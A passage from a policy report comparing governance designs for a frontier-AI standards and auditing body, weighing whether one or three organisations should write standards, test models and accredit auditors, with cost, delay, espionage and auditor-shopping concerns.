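| A founder stops paying | Payment | Money stops at renewal | Money continues for three years | The other owners can pay and take its share | Money stops at renewal |
| The founders want a weaker standard | Adopting or changing a standard | Any two can adopt it | Six of nine outside experts must agree | All three must agree | All three must agree |
| An outsider offers to buy the body | Sale | Any two can sell the standards | The trustees must refuse | All three can sell together | No shares for sale, but it can seek a steering seat |
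| A new developer seeks entry | Entry | Any two can admit it | It gets the founders' terms, without a vote | Any founder can refuse | Any founder can refuse it a steering seat |
| Government wants continuing supervision | Public supervision | Any two can accept | The trustees can accept | Any founder can refuse | The host must agree |

### One body or three

Any of the four candidates could write standards, test models and qualify auditors by itself, or leave some of those jobs to others. Thomas would keep the work in one organisation but separate the staff who design tests from those who audit developers. NTIA describes how American accounting splits the work between FASB and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which handles auditing.

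Having separate bodies write limits, run tests and approve auditors helps most when a standard turns out to be wrong. Suppose a model passes every test and then helps someone break into a hospital's computers. If one body did all three jobs, its chief executive would have reason to play down the failure. A separate tester could report that the limit was too lenient without embarrassing its own management. Separate bodies can also have different funders, so a developer that paid for testing tools would gain no influence over the people who set the limits.

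The extra staff would cost relatively little. Suppose a single body employs 20 people in finance, law, personnel and computer security. If three bodies needed ten each, they would employ ten more in total. At $300,000 a person, that adds $3 million a year, or 5% of the $60 million budget. Three sets of secure computers could cost much more.

The loss of speed may matter more. Suppose researchers find a new way to misuse models, and one body needs six weeks to revise the standard, build a test and instruct auditors. If three bodies split that work, and the testers and the accreditor each had to wait a month for a board meeting, the change would take more than three months. The bodies could avoid most of this delay by working on drafts together and letting their staff approve urgent changes that expire after a few months.

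Access to confidential models is the hardest part to divide among separate organisations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI audits as relying on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Testers need this access, but standards writers also need to know why a model failed, and an accreditor can't judge an auditor's work without seeing some of the evidence. Developers would have to trust all three organisations with their secrets, and a spy could steal those secrets by breaking into the least secure one.

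Nguyen and colleagues expect any organisation with early access to every frontier model to become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. They propose sorting findings into public ratings, confidential reports for the developer and classified details. The standards writers could then work mostly from summaries, although a summary might omit the detail that showed why a test missed something. The accreditor could inspect a sample of audits on the tester's or developer's premises without keeping copies.

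Separation can also fail if the testers compete for customers. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, criticises plans for a market of licensed verifiers because a developer could leave a strict verifier for a more lenient one, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before 2008. He doubts that penalties would prevent this, and notes that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000.

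He objects to letting developers choose their testers, and fixing that doesn't require putting every job back into one body. A separate accreditor could assign the testers, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Each developer would then have to sign an access agreement covering any tester on the accreditor's list, since otherwise a developer could reject a strict tester by refusing to show it the model.
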